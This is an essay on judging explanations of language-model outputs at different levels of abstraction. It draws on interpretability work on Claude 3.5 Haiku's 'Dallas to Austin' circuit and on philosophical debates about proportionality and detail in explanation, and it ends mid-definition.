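# Judging explanations of AI model behaviour at different levels of abstraction

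## Explaining a model's output at different levels

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Researchers can explain why it produced one continuation rather than another in very different terms. They can list the numbers the program computed, diagram the parts that produced the output, or say in a sentence what the model represents or what its goal is. All of these explanations may be true of the same output. Philosophers of science have long argued about which kind of explanation is better, and in particular about whether leaving out detail improves an explanation. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained models produce their outputs, now provides new cases for that argument.

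Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum. Here it is always an output of a model, or a pattern in its outputs.

### From text to activations

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps in a transformer, the design that all modern language models share. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding layer then turns each of these numbers into a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training.

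A stack of layers then rewrites the vectors. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again.

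A model's weights are numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Explaining a single output requires the activations, or something that stands in for them, because the weights are the same for every input, whether the prompt is about Dallas or Oakland.

Anyone who has the model's weights can repeat every multiplication behind an output, but the numbers are hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann point out that although the hardware and the program are both well understood, researchers still fail to predict what models can do from the training objective, the data and the architecture.

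### Features, circuits and interventions

Explaining a model one neuron at a time works badly, although it is the obvious place to start. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 attempt in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of what neurons in the smaller GPT-2 respond to, such as words connected with the military. The descriptions tracked the behaviour of more than a thousand neurons well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed to do so for the vast majority. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so have to spread each concept over many neurons.

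Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to represent something. In *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) find features by training a second network, a "cross-layer transcoder", to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. The transcoder has a very large number of units, each of which is a feature, and its training penalises inaccuracy and having many units active at once. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the reconstruction at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

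Features have no labels after training. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and checks which output tokens it promotes.

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers claim carries out a particular task. It can be described as a set of features and the influences between them. Researchers test such a claim by intervening, which means setting an activation to a chosen value during a run and observing what changes downstream. They need this test because a feature could be active at every mention of Texas and still have no effect on the model's output. The Python package *circuit-tracer* lets people draw circuits and run interventions on any model that already has trained transcoders.

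### Marr's levels

The idea that one system has several correct descriptions is older than language models. The neuroscientist David Marr held that to understand an information-processing system one has to study it at three levels. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate them with a supermarket cash register:

- At the computational level, the register adds. This is a statement of what it computes.
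- At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows some procedure. With decimal numerals, it adds the last digits first and carries when the sum passes ten; with binary or Roman numerals the steps would differ.
- At the implementation level, there are gears or silicon circuits that carry out the steps.

A description at one level can stay true when the levels below it change. A cash register still adds if the manufacturer switches from decimal to binary, and it can use the same decimal procedure whether it is built from gears or silicon.

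He and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state which level a claim belongs to. The claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, then chooses a matching verb is algorithmic. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural is about implementation. They sort research on deception by AI systems the same way, and find that most existing work concerns implementation, while the computational question (what counts as lying for such a system, and what purpose the lying serves) has received relatively little attention.

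Marr's levels do not fit language models perfectly. Taken literally, the implementation level would be the chip that runs the model, which hardly any interpretability researchers study. He et al. instead use this level for neurons, layers and circuits. Keller and Eisenmann also place neurons there, but they put circuit analysis at the algorithmic level. Both placements are defensible, because a circuit of features has a location in the network and is also a sequence of steps. Marr's levels separate questions about a system, and a single finding may answer two of them.

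A simpler notion of level is enough for comparing explanations. A level is a vocabulary for describing a system, and one level is higher than another if it groups many of the other's states together. "The Texas features are active" is true of many different sets of activations, so it is at a higher level than a list of activations. "The model represents Texas" is at least as high, but it also requires a justification for moving from the pattern to the word "represents". Researchers have tried to provide one with a formal theory called causal abstraction.

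He and his colleagues hold that no level is complete by itself and that each adds something the others lack. That may be right about understanding a whole system, but it gives little help to someone deciding what to include in an explanation of a single output.

### The Dallas prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the transcoder method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin" (98 percent probability). A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, and the output alone does not show which.

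To find out, they drew an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the influences that led to one output on one prompt. They first replaced the model's neurons with the transcoder's features. They held the attention patterns at the values these had on this prompt, and added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the substitute gave exactly the original output. Ameisen and colleagues explain what the freezing is for: with the attention patterns and a few other quantities held still, the direct influence of one feature on another becomes linear. If *s* is an earlier feature and *t* a later one, the strength of the arrow between them is

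A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of *s* on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two. The arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input. The researchers then traced back from "Austin", dropped the features and arrows that contributed little, and sorted the remaining features by hand into groups with a shared label, which they call supernodes.

The "Texas" group, for example, contains several features that each respond to something narrower than Texas, though none is specific to Dallas or Austin. One is active on text about law and government in the state. Its legal side has little to do with this prompt, but Lindsey and colleagues grouped it with the others because they all seem to play the same role here. A "say Austin" group includes a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas, but it matters on this prompt mainly because it promotes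 the token "Austin".

In the finished graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". In parallel, the "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". Alongside this two-step route, another arrow runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

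All of this describes the substitute and only suggests something about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues next experimented on the original model, inhibiting one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened and "say a capital" hardly changed. The model still named state capitals, but now they were Albany (34 percent) and Sacramento (33 percent). When they inhibited "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" hardly changed. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model stopped completing the sentence with capitals.

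In the more striking test, the researchers swapped features between prompts. They ran similar prompts about other places and noted which features took the place of the "Texas" features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the ones from the other prompts. The text of the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

| Features put in place of "Texas" | City in the prompt they came from | Strength of the injected features | Most probable output |
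|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

In every case the model answered with the capital of the place whose features it had received. The three places that are not American states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features of these places may fit less naturally into a mechanism that was processing a state.

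Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, so it doesn't show that the graph is accurate. The technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct effects by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's actual output, such as those produced by the swaps. In a broader check of the method, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graphs with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also found that the substitute and the original respond fairly similarly one layer after a disturbance, but that their responses increasingly differ over later layers.

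Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a lower rate than the Dallas case might suggest. They published the successes, which they call a biased sample, and say that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to the labels themselves. Because people sort the features and name the groups, researchers risk mistaking their own categories for discoveries about the network. The swaps are evidence against the strong version of this objection. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured any effects, and swapping one arbitrary bundle of features for another would be unlikely to change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. A weaker version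 still holds, because somebody assembled the "Texas" group for this prompt, and the feature for law and government might well belong in a different group on a prompt about Texan courts.

### Three explanations of "Austin"

Suppose, then, that someone asks why the model answered "Austin". There are at least three ways to reply.

**By exact activations.** This explanation lists the numbers the network computed on this prompt, by position and layer, and is far too long to read. Given the network's weights, any run that produces the same numbers gives "Austin" the highest probability.

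**By features.** The prompt activated the "Dallas" and "capital" features. The "Dallas" features then activated the "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activated the "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features, along with a smaller direct effect from the "Dallas" features, made "Austin" the most likely next token.

**By a rule.** The model names the capital of whichever state it represents. It represented Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin.

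The rule goes further than anything Lindsey and colleagues claim. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts, and say they cannot guarantee that the same holds in other contexts. Five swaps on one sentence are encouraging but do not establish a rule for fifty states. But the rule may also be too narrow, since the swaps also worked for a province, a country and an empire.

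The replies differ in how much they help a reader predict what the model does on another prompt. A reader with only the list of activations learns nothing about the Oakland prompt, where the numbers are different. A reader with the feature diagram can guess that Oakland will produce a similar one, but Lindsey and colleagues still had to run the prompt and draw the graph to find the California features. A reader with the rule can predict "Sacramento" immediately, assuming the model represents California.

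But the rule omits the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and it doesn't explain why the model wavered between Albany and Sacramento once the "Dallas" features were inhibited. The rule would also be false as stated if the model got even one state's capital wrong while representing the state correctly, whereas the list of activations would still be true. However, a tiny change in one of the list's numbers would almost certainly have left the answer the same, so it is hard to believe that the model answered "Austin" because that number had exactly the value it did.

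Each reply also has two parts. The base describes what was true on this run, and the link is a general conditional that leads from the base to the output. A virtue in one part is not necessarily a virtue in the other. Which of the three replies best explains "Austin", and why?

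## The view that good explanations leave detail out

Many philosophers would reject the list of activations as an explanation of the model's output "Austin", because nearly every number in it could have been slightly different without changing that output. They think an explanation is better when it leaves out details that made no difference to the outcome. They use the same idea to argue that physics doesn't always explain things better than psychology, biology or economics. Much of the debate has focused on two small examples.

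### The peg and the pigeon

A square peg with one-inch sides won't go through a round hole one inch across. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam compared two explanations of this. One gives the position of every molecule in the peg and around the hole. The other is that the peg is square and the hole is round. Putnam preferred the second explanation. The square's diagonal is about 1.4 inches, so no rigid peg of that size and shape will fit, whatever it is made of. Darren Bradley notes in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?* (2020) that philosophers often take cases like this to show that explanations should omit detail.

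In an example Stephen Yablo gave in 1992, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), a post that summarises part of James Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, Yablo thought it better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, and even thought the claim about scarlet false. That claim is too narrow, since Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. Saying that she pecked because the target was coloured would be too broad, since she would have ignored a blue one. Yablo called a cause "proportional" to its effect when it avoids both faults.

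Philosophers soon applied the idea to an older problem about minds. If the state of a monkey's brain is enough to make its arm move, the monkey's intention to reach seems to have no causal role. Some philosophers reply that the exact brain state is too specific to count as the cause, because the monkey would still have reached if slightly different neural activity had carried the same intention. On this view, the intention is the proportional cause. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of this literature, points to a gap in the reply. Even if the exact brain state didn't make the difference, it was still sufficient for the movement, and a critic can argue that this alone leaves the intention without a causal role.

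### Reasons for leaving detail out

A preference for "red" over "scarlet" needs a reason behind it, and the reasons on offer don't all amount to the same thing.

Yablo's own test compares a cause with more specific and more general versions of itself. One event "screens off" another from an effect if the effect would still have happened with the first event but without the second. Redness screens off scarletness, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Being coloured doesn't screen off redness, because she would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red. A proportional cause screens off all its more specific versions, and none of its more general versions screens it off.

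Woodward builds proportionality into a broader theory, interventionism. On this theory, to explain an outcome is to identify changes to its causes that would have changed the outcome. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, quotes the condition that Woodward set for a proportional explanation. It must (a) convey accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and (b) convey only such information, so that no two settings of the cause go with the same effect. Blanchard applies this condition to several ways of describing what Sophie saw:

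- "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails (a). It implies that a crimson target would have prevented the peck, which is false.
- A separate value for every shade, with the correct response attached to each, passes (a) but fails (b), because it separates shades that Sophie treats alike.
- "Red or not red" passes both.

Part (b) is too strict. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober imagined a case where Y depends on X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. If X was in fact 3, then "X = 3 caused Y = 6" seems true, although 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward agrees. In the book he treats proportionality as a matter of degree and distinguishes causal claims that report a dependence that doesn't exist from those that leave out one that does. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" has only the second fault, so it can be true and still be a worse explanation.

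Once Woodward drops (b), the condition no longer favours "red" over a full table of shades, and a complete physical description of the target and the bird best satisfies what remains of it. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports that he now holds that proportionality permits coarse descriptions without requiring them. He adds that nobody has the complete physical description, so the most proportional explanation available in practice is always a higher-level one.

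Michael Strevens starts from difference-making. His procedure takes a set of causes that was sufficient for the effect and removes or blurs their details for as long as the effect still follows. The result is the most general sufficient cause, and the details lost made no difference. In an example of Blanchard's, Suzy throws a rock at a window at 3.8 metres per second and the window breaks, as it would have at any speed above 3. The procedure would replace "at 3.8 metres per second" with "faster than 3 metres per second", but not with "faster than 2", because a rock at 2.5 would have bounced off. The explanation still contains a number, but it is the threshold for breaking the window rather than the rock's measured speed.

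Brad Weslake argues against the view that no explanation can be deeper than one from fundamental physics. He holds that an explanation gains what he calls explanatory depth by applying to more possible systems, including systems that have never existed. Many alternative laws of nature could support the same high-level pattern. For example, a square peg would also stick in a universe with somewhat different atoms. So for Weslake, the laws of physics are themselves surplus detail in a physical explanation of the peg.

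### Clarke's four kinds of abstractness

Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers only appear to agree about abstract explanations, because they mean at least four different things by the word. His running example is a woman called Eve who has taken the drug mescaline and hallucinated. The dose needed depends on species, sex and body mass. A full explanation would be that Eve weighs 70 kilograms and took over 1,000 milligrams, that 1,000 is the threshold for a woman of that weight, and that any mammal hallucinates above its own threshold. Each part of this can become more or less abstract:

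| What varies | More abstract | Less abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals covered by the generalisation | Any mammal | Any human |
| Conditions covered by the generalisation | Every dose, above or below the threshold | Only doses of 0–1 mg and 5,000–5,001 mg |
| Strength of the particular facts | Eve took over 1,000 mg | Eve took exactly 2,500 mg |
| Ease of following the wording | "Over 1,000 mg" | "Over 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)² mg" |

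In principle, each can vary independently of the others, and philosophers value them for different reasons. Woodward values a wide range of conditions because a generalisation that covers more doses lets us answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise. Jerry Fodor, on Clarke's reading, values a wide range of individuals because he thinks explanations need laws and a law has to cover every case we are entitled to predict from it. Weslake probably has weaker particular facts in mind. Harold Kincaid argues for simple wording, but Clarke thinks he is right only about beings like us, because a perfect mathematician would learn as much from the clumsy expression in the last row as from the plain one.

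Clarke also distinguishes the claim that a more abstract explanation helps with more cases from the claim that it explains each case better. A generalisation about all mammals obviously helps with more cases than one about humans, since it can also explain the hallucinations of a monkey called Mojo. It is much less obvious that covering Mojo improves the explanation of Eve's hallucinations. Clarke finds that philosophers who praise explanations for applying to many systems are often unclear about which claim they mean. Only the second claim matters to someone who wants to know why one model gave one answer.

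The first two rows of the table concern the link and the third concerns the base, but Clarke's main argument for a less specific base depends on the link. When someone says only that Eve took over 1,000 milligrams, listeners infer that any dose above that would have made her hallucinate and any dose below it would not. Saying that she took exactly 2,500 milligrams suggests a comparison with taking none, so listeners learn nothing about the doses in between. The vaguer fact is therefore valuable for the general claim it conveys, and a speaker who states that claim outright seems free to give the exact dose as well.

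Higher-level explanations aren't always more abstract in all four ways. Clarke imagines two epidemiologists who explain why over a million people in a society carried herpes in 1990. One traces each carrier's infection back through a chain of named individuals. The other cites the 900,000 carriers of the year before, the structure of the sexual network and the scarcity of condoms, and applies an equation that predicts the next year's total. The second explanation uses weaker facts and is far easier to follow. But its generalisation isn't broader in either sense, because it applies to populations while the first explanation's applies to people, and neither class contains the other.

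### Franklin-Hall's objection and Blanchard's reply

A theory that favours leaving detail out also needs a limit on how much to leave out. Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that Woodward's theory either doesn't favour higher-level explanations or favours ever more abstract ones without limit.

She first changes what "scarlet" contrasts with. Woodward had assumed that the alternative to a scarlet target was any target that wasn't scarlet. If the alternative is instead a cyan target, Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the two settings of the cause correspond to two outcomes, as (a) and (b) require. "Scarlet rather than cyan" therefore meets these conditions as well as "red rather than not red" does. The same method works for any event. However detailed the description of what happened, one can choose an equally detailed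 alternative that would have led to the other outcome.

Woodward's defenders could answer that "scarlet rather than cyan" leaves too much out, because it doesn't cover crimson or green. They could require an exhaustive explanation, one that covers every circumstance in which Sophie would or would not have pecked. But Sophie would also have pecked if someone had fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The most exhaustive explanation is then that she saw a red target *or* received food *or* felt a tickle *or* had her brain stimulated. Similarly, if rabbits are scarce because foxes multiplied, the exhaustive explanation would also have to mention floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse warrens. No ecologist explains a low rabbit count this way, and such a list barely indicates what happened to the rabbits.

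Franklin-Hall then considers whether stability could favour the shorter explanation. A causal relationship is more stable the fewer background conditions it needs. Pecking at red needs light and a working optic pathway, while the long list needs those and, for instance, enough moving air to carry the smell of food. So the claim about red is more stable. But one can write the background conditions into the list, for example as "a red target in good light, or food in moving air". No background conditions are then left to disturb the relationship, and the bloated explanation again counts as better. She concludes that interventionists need some limit on what may count as a variable. They could admit only "natural" properties, or only factors that people can actually manipulate. She is wary of the first option because in practice it might mean copying whatever categories scientists already use.

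Blanchard replies that Franklin-Hall has misunderstood what exhaustiveness is for. Interventionists want to identify changes that would have changed the outcome. "Red rather than not red" covers the change identified by "scarlet rather than cyan", since cyan isn't red, and it covers many other changes too. The long list has no such advantage over "red". Someone told that Sophie pecked because the target was red learns that changing only its colour would have prevented the peck. They wouldn't learn this from being told only that one item on the list occurred, because for all they know a person was tickling her and a different colour would have made no difference.

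Blanchard therefore counts exhaustiveness as a virtue only when the added circumstances are alternatives to those already covered, meaning that they can't occur together. Scarlet and crimson meet this condition because a target can't be both all over, but a red target and tickling don't, because someone can tickle the pigeon while the target is red. The condition makes "red" a better explanation than "scarlet" but doesn't rank "red" against the long list, so he adds a principle he calls Specificity. If an explanation lumps together several independent factors, and changing only one of them would have changed the outcome, an explanation that cites that factor alone is better. He limits this account to single events and would accept the full list as an explanation of why pigeons peck in general.

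This answers the second half of Franklin-Hall's objection well, and it needs no theory of natural properties. It also departs somewhat from the view that leaving detail out is good in itself. Blanchard objects that the long list doesn't tell a listener what actually happened. A speaker could fix that by adding "and in fact the target was red", which puts a detail back.

Other defences of omission face the same problem. Blanchard points out that Weslake's standard seems to favour the list over "red", because the list applies to more possible cases, and that Strevens's seems to as well, because seeing red wasn't strictly necessary for the peck. Yablo himself noticed another problem, which is that "some object with suitable momentum moved" would have to replace "Lucy dropped that rock" as the cause of a ruined sandcastle. Applied consistently, this reasoning would remove every individual from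 every explanation, including people we might want to hold responsible.

### Bradley's objections

Bradley asks why omitting detail would improve an explanation at all. He considers the reasons above and finds none sufficient.

Whether a property made a difference depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Whether the target's being scarlet made a difference to Sophie, for example, depends on what colour it would have been otherwise, so the explanation has to include a contrast. Bradley argues that an explanation can include the contrast and still keep the detail.

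Weslake's main argument is that we should count abstraction as a virtue because this best explains why higher-level explanations can be better. Bradley calls this circular. Someone who denies that higher-level explanations are ever better has nothing to explain, and someone who asks why they are better learns only that they would be preferable if leaving out detail were a virtue. The objection is fair if Weslake wants to convert a reductionist who thinks that physics always explains best. It is weaker if the argument is meant for someone who already agrees that the higher-level explanation of the peg is better and wants a principle that fits this judgement. Even then, Weslake would have to show that no other principle fits as well.

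Perhaps less detailed explanations cover more actual events. The temperature of a gas can explain why many different balloons filled, while the exact velocities of its molecules will probably never recur. Bradley answers that the velocities also explain more events, because they account for the movement of each molecule in a balloon's skin. That is true, but those extra events all belong to one balloon on one occasion, and the defender of temperature had other balloons in mind. Bradley's answer still supports a more modest point, that "explains more events" doesn't settle which explanation is better until someone says which events count.

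He is most sympathetic to the idea that less detailed explanations would still have held if things had started out differently. He accepts that this robustness is good, but thinks it comes from something more basic, the logical strength of the link.

Detail also clearly helps in some cases. "Socrates died because he drank hemlock" seems better than "Socrates died because he drank poison". "The building collapsed because it was structurally unsound" is worse than an account of how tension cracked the keystone, so omitting detail does not always improve an explanation. Lindley Darden, who studies explanation in biology, warns about "filler terms" that hide gaps in an account of a mechanism and make it look complete. Defenders of omission will say that they only meant *irrelevant* detail. Bradley replies that nobody recommends leaving out relevant detail, so the qualification adds little without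 a test of relevance, and the proposed tests are what the dispute is about.

### What people prefer

Most of these arguments rest on somebody's sense that one explanation is better than another, so it would be useful to know how widely people share that sense. Writing in 2021, Woodward knew of very little systematic research on the cases philosophers use, and of none on whether people prefer "red" to "scarlet", though he thought it would be easy to find out. The one exception he knew of was a series of experiments by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng, published in 2000. They found that considerations much like proportionality strongly influenced people's causal judgements, although they didn't use the word. According to The Brains Blog, Woodward recommends asking people to rate the strength of a causal claim on a scale, because he thinks proportionality comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no question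 would miss.

Results of this kind could more easily support a claim about how people judge explanations than a claim about which explanations are better. Woodward asks separately whether people value proportionality and whether valuing it serves their goals in reasoning about causes. Experiments are still relevant to which explanations are better, though. Franklin-Hall rejects theories of explanation that conflict with the explanations scientists actually give, so evidence about scientists' preferences would bear directly on her argument.

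A preference for the shorter explanation would also be hard to interpret. Bradley attributes much of our dislike of surplus detail to ordinary rules of conversation, such as not telling people more than they need to know. If so, someone who rates "scarlet" lower may be objecting that the speaker gave unnecessary detail, not that the
statement explains less well. An experiment would have to measure how well a statement explains separately from how appropriate it is to say, which a single rating of "how good is this explanation?" can't do.

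### Omission in interpretability

Interpretability researchers face a similar choice. They can try to reverse engineer a network completely and treat anything missing from an explanation as unfinished work, or they can look for the right abstraction and count dropping most of the numbers as progress. The philosophers above wrote about pegs, pigeons and foxes, so applying their standards to a language model is an extrapolation, but it does change the argument in a few places.

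Anyone with a language model's weights can run the Dallas prompt and record every activation, so Woodward's fallback position, that nobody has the complete low-level description, is false of language models. If coarse explanations are better here, it could be because nobody can read the complete description, but not because it is unavailable. That reason appeals to Clarke's fourth kind of abstractness, which matters only to readers with limited minds.

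Franklin-Hall's cyan example also has a close counterpart in the experiment where replacing "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to Sacramento. The result fits an explanation in terms of features, but it fits one in terms of exact activations equally well, because the swap also replaced one exact list of activations with another, and the two lists correspond to the two answers. A successful swap therefore shows that something in the altered activations mattered, but not that "Texas" is the right level at which to describe it.

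Blanchard's distinction between alternatives and independent factors helps in choosing a level. A feature has only one activation at a time, so its possible values are alternatives, like shades of red. This favours replacing the exact value with the range over which the model would still have answered "Austin", much as "faster than 3 metres per second" replaced 3.8. The members of the "Texas" group, however, are separate features, and several can be active together. The researchers inhibited and swapped them as a group, so the results don't show whether the feature for law and government contributed anything on this prompt. If it didn't, Specificity favours an explanation that names the features that mattered over one that cites only activity somewhere in the group.

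The rule about state capitals leaves out the mechanism shown in the feature diagram. Franklin-Hall distinguishes omitting a mechanism from describing a cause less precisely, and notes that interventionists will always prefer to include the mechanism. A reader can work out from the diagram, but not from the rule alone, what should happen if someone suppresses the "say a capital" features. So even if Woodward's theory supports the move from exact activations to features, it doesn't support the further move from features to the rule.

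The rule does well by Weslake's standard because it would also fit another model with entirely different circuits, or a schoolchild who has learned the fifty state capitals. It applies this broadly partly because it ignores the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Someone who wants to know what many possible systems have in common doesn't need that detail, but it may be part of the answer for someone who wants to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" on this prompt.

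## The view that good explanations have logically strong links

In an example devised by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit in 1992, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed during a performance, though a cough from anyone else would have been just as annoying. Someone who wants explanations to leave out irrelevant detail would not mention Bob, since it made no difference who coughed, while someone who values detail would mention him because he was the one who did. In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley uses the example to argue that each side is right about one part of the explanation.

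### How less detail can give more information

Bradley takes his division of explanations into base and link from Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who wrote in 1948 that an explanation combines statements of particular conditions with statements of general laws. But Bradley's links don't have to be laws of nature, or even causal. The link in Putnam's peg example, for instance, is closer to geometry than to physics.

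Bradley proposes judging both parts by their logical strength. One claim is stronger than another if it entails the other but not vice versa, and he treats "stronger" and "more informative" as equivalent. "Bob coughed" is stronger than "someone coughed" because it entails that someone coughed and also identifies the person. A conditional, however, becomes stronger when its "if" part becomes weaker. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is stronger than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed" because it also covers Alice and everyone else in the hall.

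In general, suppose that description A entails description A′, so that every case that fits A also fits A′. If E happens in every case that fits A′, then it also happens in every case that fits A. Therefore "if A′, then E" entails "if A, then E", where both are claims about every case.

The reverse entailment fails if some possible case fits A′ but not A. Someone who knows only that Bob's coughs annoy the conductor can't rule out that the conductor is fond of Alice and forgives hers. Removing detail from the antecedent therefore adds information whenever it makes the antecedent cover more cases.

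The proof assumes that a link is a claim about every case in some range. It would fail for ordinary counterfactuals, which on the standard theories concern only the alternatives most similar to what actually happened. "If someone had coughed, the conductor would have been annoyed" can be true even though a cough too quiet to hear would have annoyed nobody. The proof does work for the material conditional of elementary logic, but that conditional is too weak to explain anything. It is true whenever its "then" part is true, so "if the sun is yellow, the conductor is annoyed" would be a true link simply because the conductor was annoyed that night. Bradley requires something stronger than a material conditional in causal explanations, and a claim about every performance, or every cough, seems strong enough.

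His preferred explanation combines the stronger base with the stronger link:

| | Base | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Bob out | Someone coughed | If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed |
| Keep Bob throughout | Bob coughed | If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed |
| Bradley's combination | Bob coughed | If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed |

Defenders of omission agree with Bradley about the antecedent. Strevens's procedure, for example, would replace "Bob coughed" with "someone coughed", which gives the link Bradley recommends. This stronger link also implies that the conductor would have been annoyed if Alice had coughed instead, so it provides the robustness that many defenders of omission value. But Bradley would include Bob in the base, whereas Strevens would leave him out.

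The standard examples can't settle this disagreement, because they leave the link unstated. A listener who hears that Sophie pecked because the target was red will probably assume that she pecks at red things, while one who hears that she pecked because it was scarlet may assume that she pecks only at scarlet things. A preference for "red" could therefore be a preference for the stronger link. A fairer comparison would state the same link both times, setting "she pecks at anything red, and this target was red" against "she pecks at anything red, and this target was scarlet". The version with "red" in the base is then much less obviously better. Clarke came close to this point when he traced the value of a vague fact to the general claim that listeners infer from it.

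The argument also doesn't favour higher levels as such. If red came in only two shades, scarlet and maroon, then "if the target is scarlet or maroon, Sophie pecks" would cover the same cases as "if the target is red, Sophie pecks". The two links would be equally strong, and Bradley officially takes no position on which is better.

### Strength as a standard for beliefs

Bradley values strength in explanations because he values it in beliefs generally. No belief is truer than the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, but many are better, and he argues that this is because they are more informative. Beliefs should therefore be judged by how informative they are, as well as by their truth and presumably the evidence for them.

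The example doesn't suit his purpose. By his definition, all mathematical truths are equally strong, because each is true in every possible case and so entails all the others. Fermat's Last Theorem is then no more informative than 1 + 1 = 2, although mathematicians spent more than three centuries trying to prove it. An example from geography would fix the argument. London has more than two inhabitants, but it is better to know that it has about nine million.

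The same difficulty arises with neural networks. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so every truth about which inputs lead to which outputs is a mathematical truth. On a strict reading, all true links about the network are therefore equally strong. Ranking them makes sense only for someone who doesn't yet know which function the network computes. Nobody knows this for any large network, because even someone who has the weights doesn't know what they do with every input.

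It is harder to say whether a standard for beliefs is also a standard for explanations. The stronger link about coughing gives us information about Alice, but Clarke had asked whether covering more cases helps to explain the case at hand. Here it seems to, because someone who learns that any cough would have had the same effect learns something about what happened with Bob, namely that the annoyance didn't depend on who coughed. The argument from belief doesn't account for this, because it applies equally to any additional truth. Mentioning the conductor's shoe size would also make an explanation stronger. Bradley accepts such consequences. He thinks that adding information always improves an explanation, and that it only seems otherwise because our time and attention are limited. A reader who finds that implausible can still accept that strong links are good, but will need a further reason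 why the information about coughing is explanatory and the shoe size isn't.

Strength is also no reason to think an explanation is true. A claim is never more probable than a weaker claim it entails, and a tautology, the weakest claim of all, is certain. Bradley concedes this and suggests that it might be better to call strength a norm of explanation than an explanatory virtue, because philosophers usually expect a virtue to count in favour of believing a hypothesis.

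Nobody seems to have published a reply to Bradley's argument. Blanchard published a rival account in the same journal in June 2020, one issue before Bradley's, but was responding to Franklin-Hall. Lemeire and Buijsman apply the debate about abstraction to explanations of AI systems, but they define the right level using Kolmogorov complexity (roughly the length of the shortest program that generates a description) rather than logical strength.

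### Sufficient reasons

Computer scientists in a field called formal explainability have arrived at a similar standard for practical reasons, though there seems to be no published comparison with Bradley. They study classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of several classes. A classifier might sort patients into high and low risk of a heart attack on the basis of thirteen numbers, such as age and cholesterol level. (This literature calls those numbers "features", but they are parts of the input and have nothing to do with the features inside a language model.)

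Suppose that a classifier assigns the class c to an input v. Write κ(x) for the class it assigns to any input x. A sufficient reason, which many papers call an abductive explanation, is a set S of positions in the input such that

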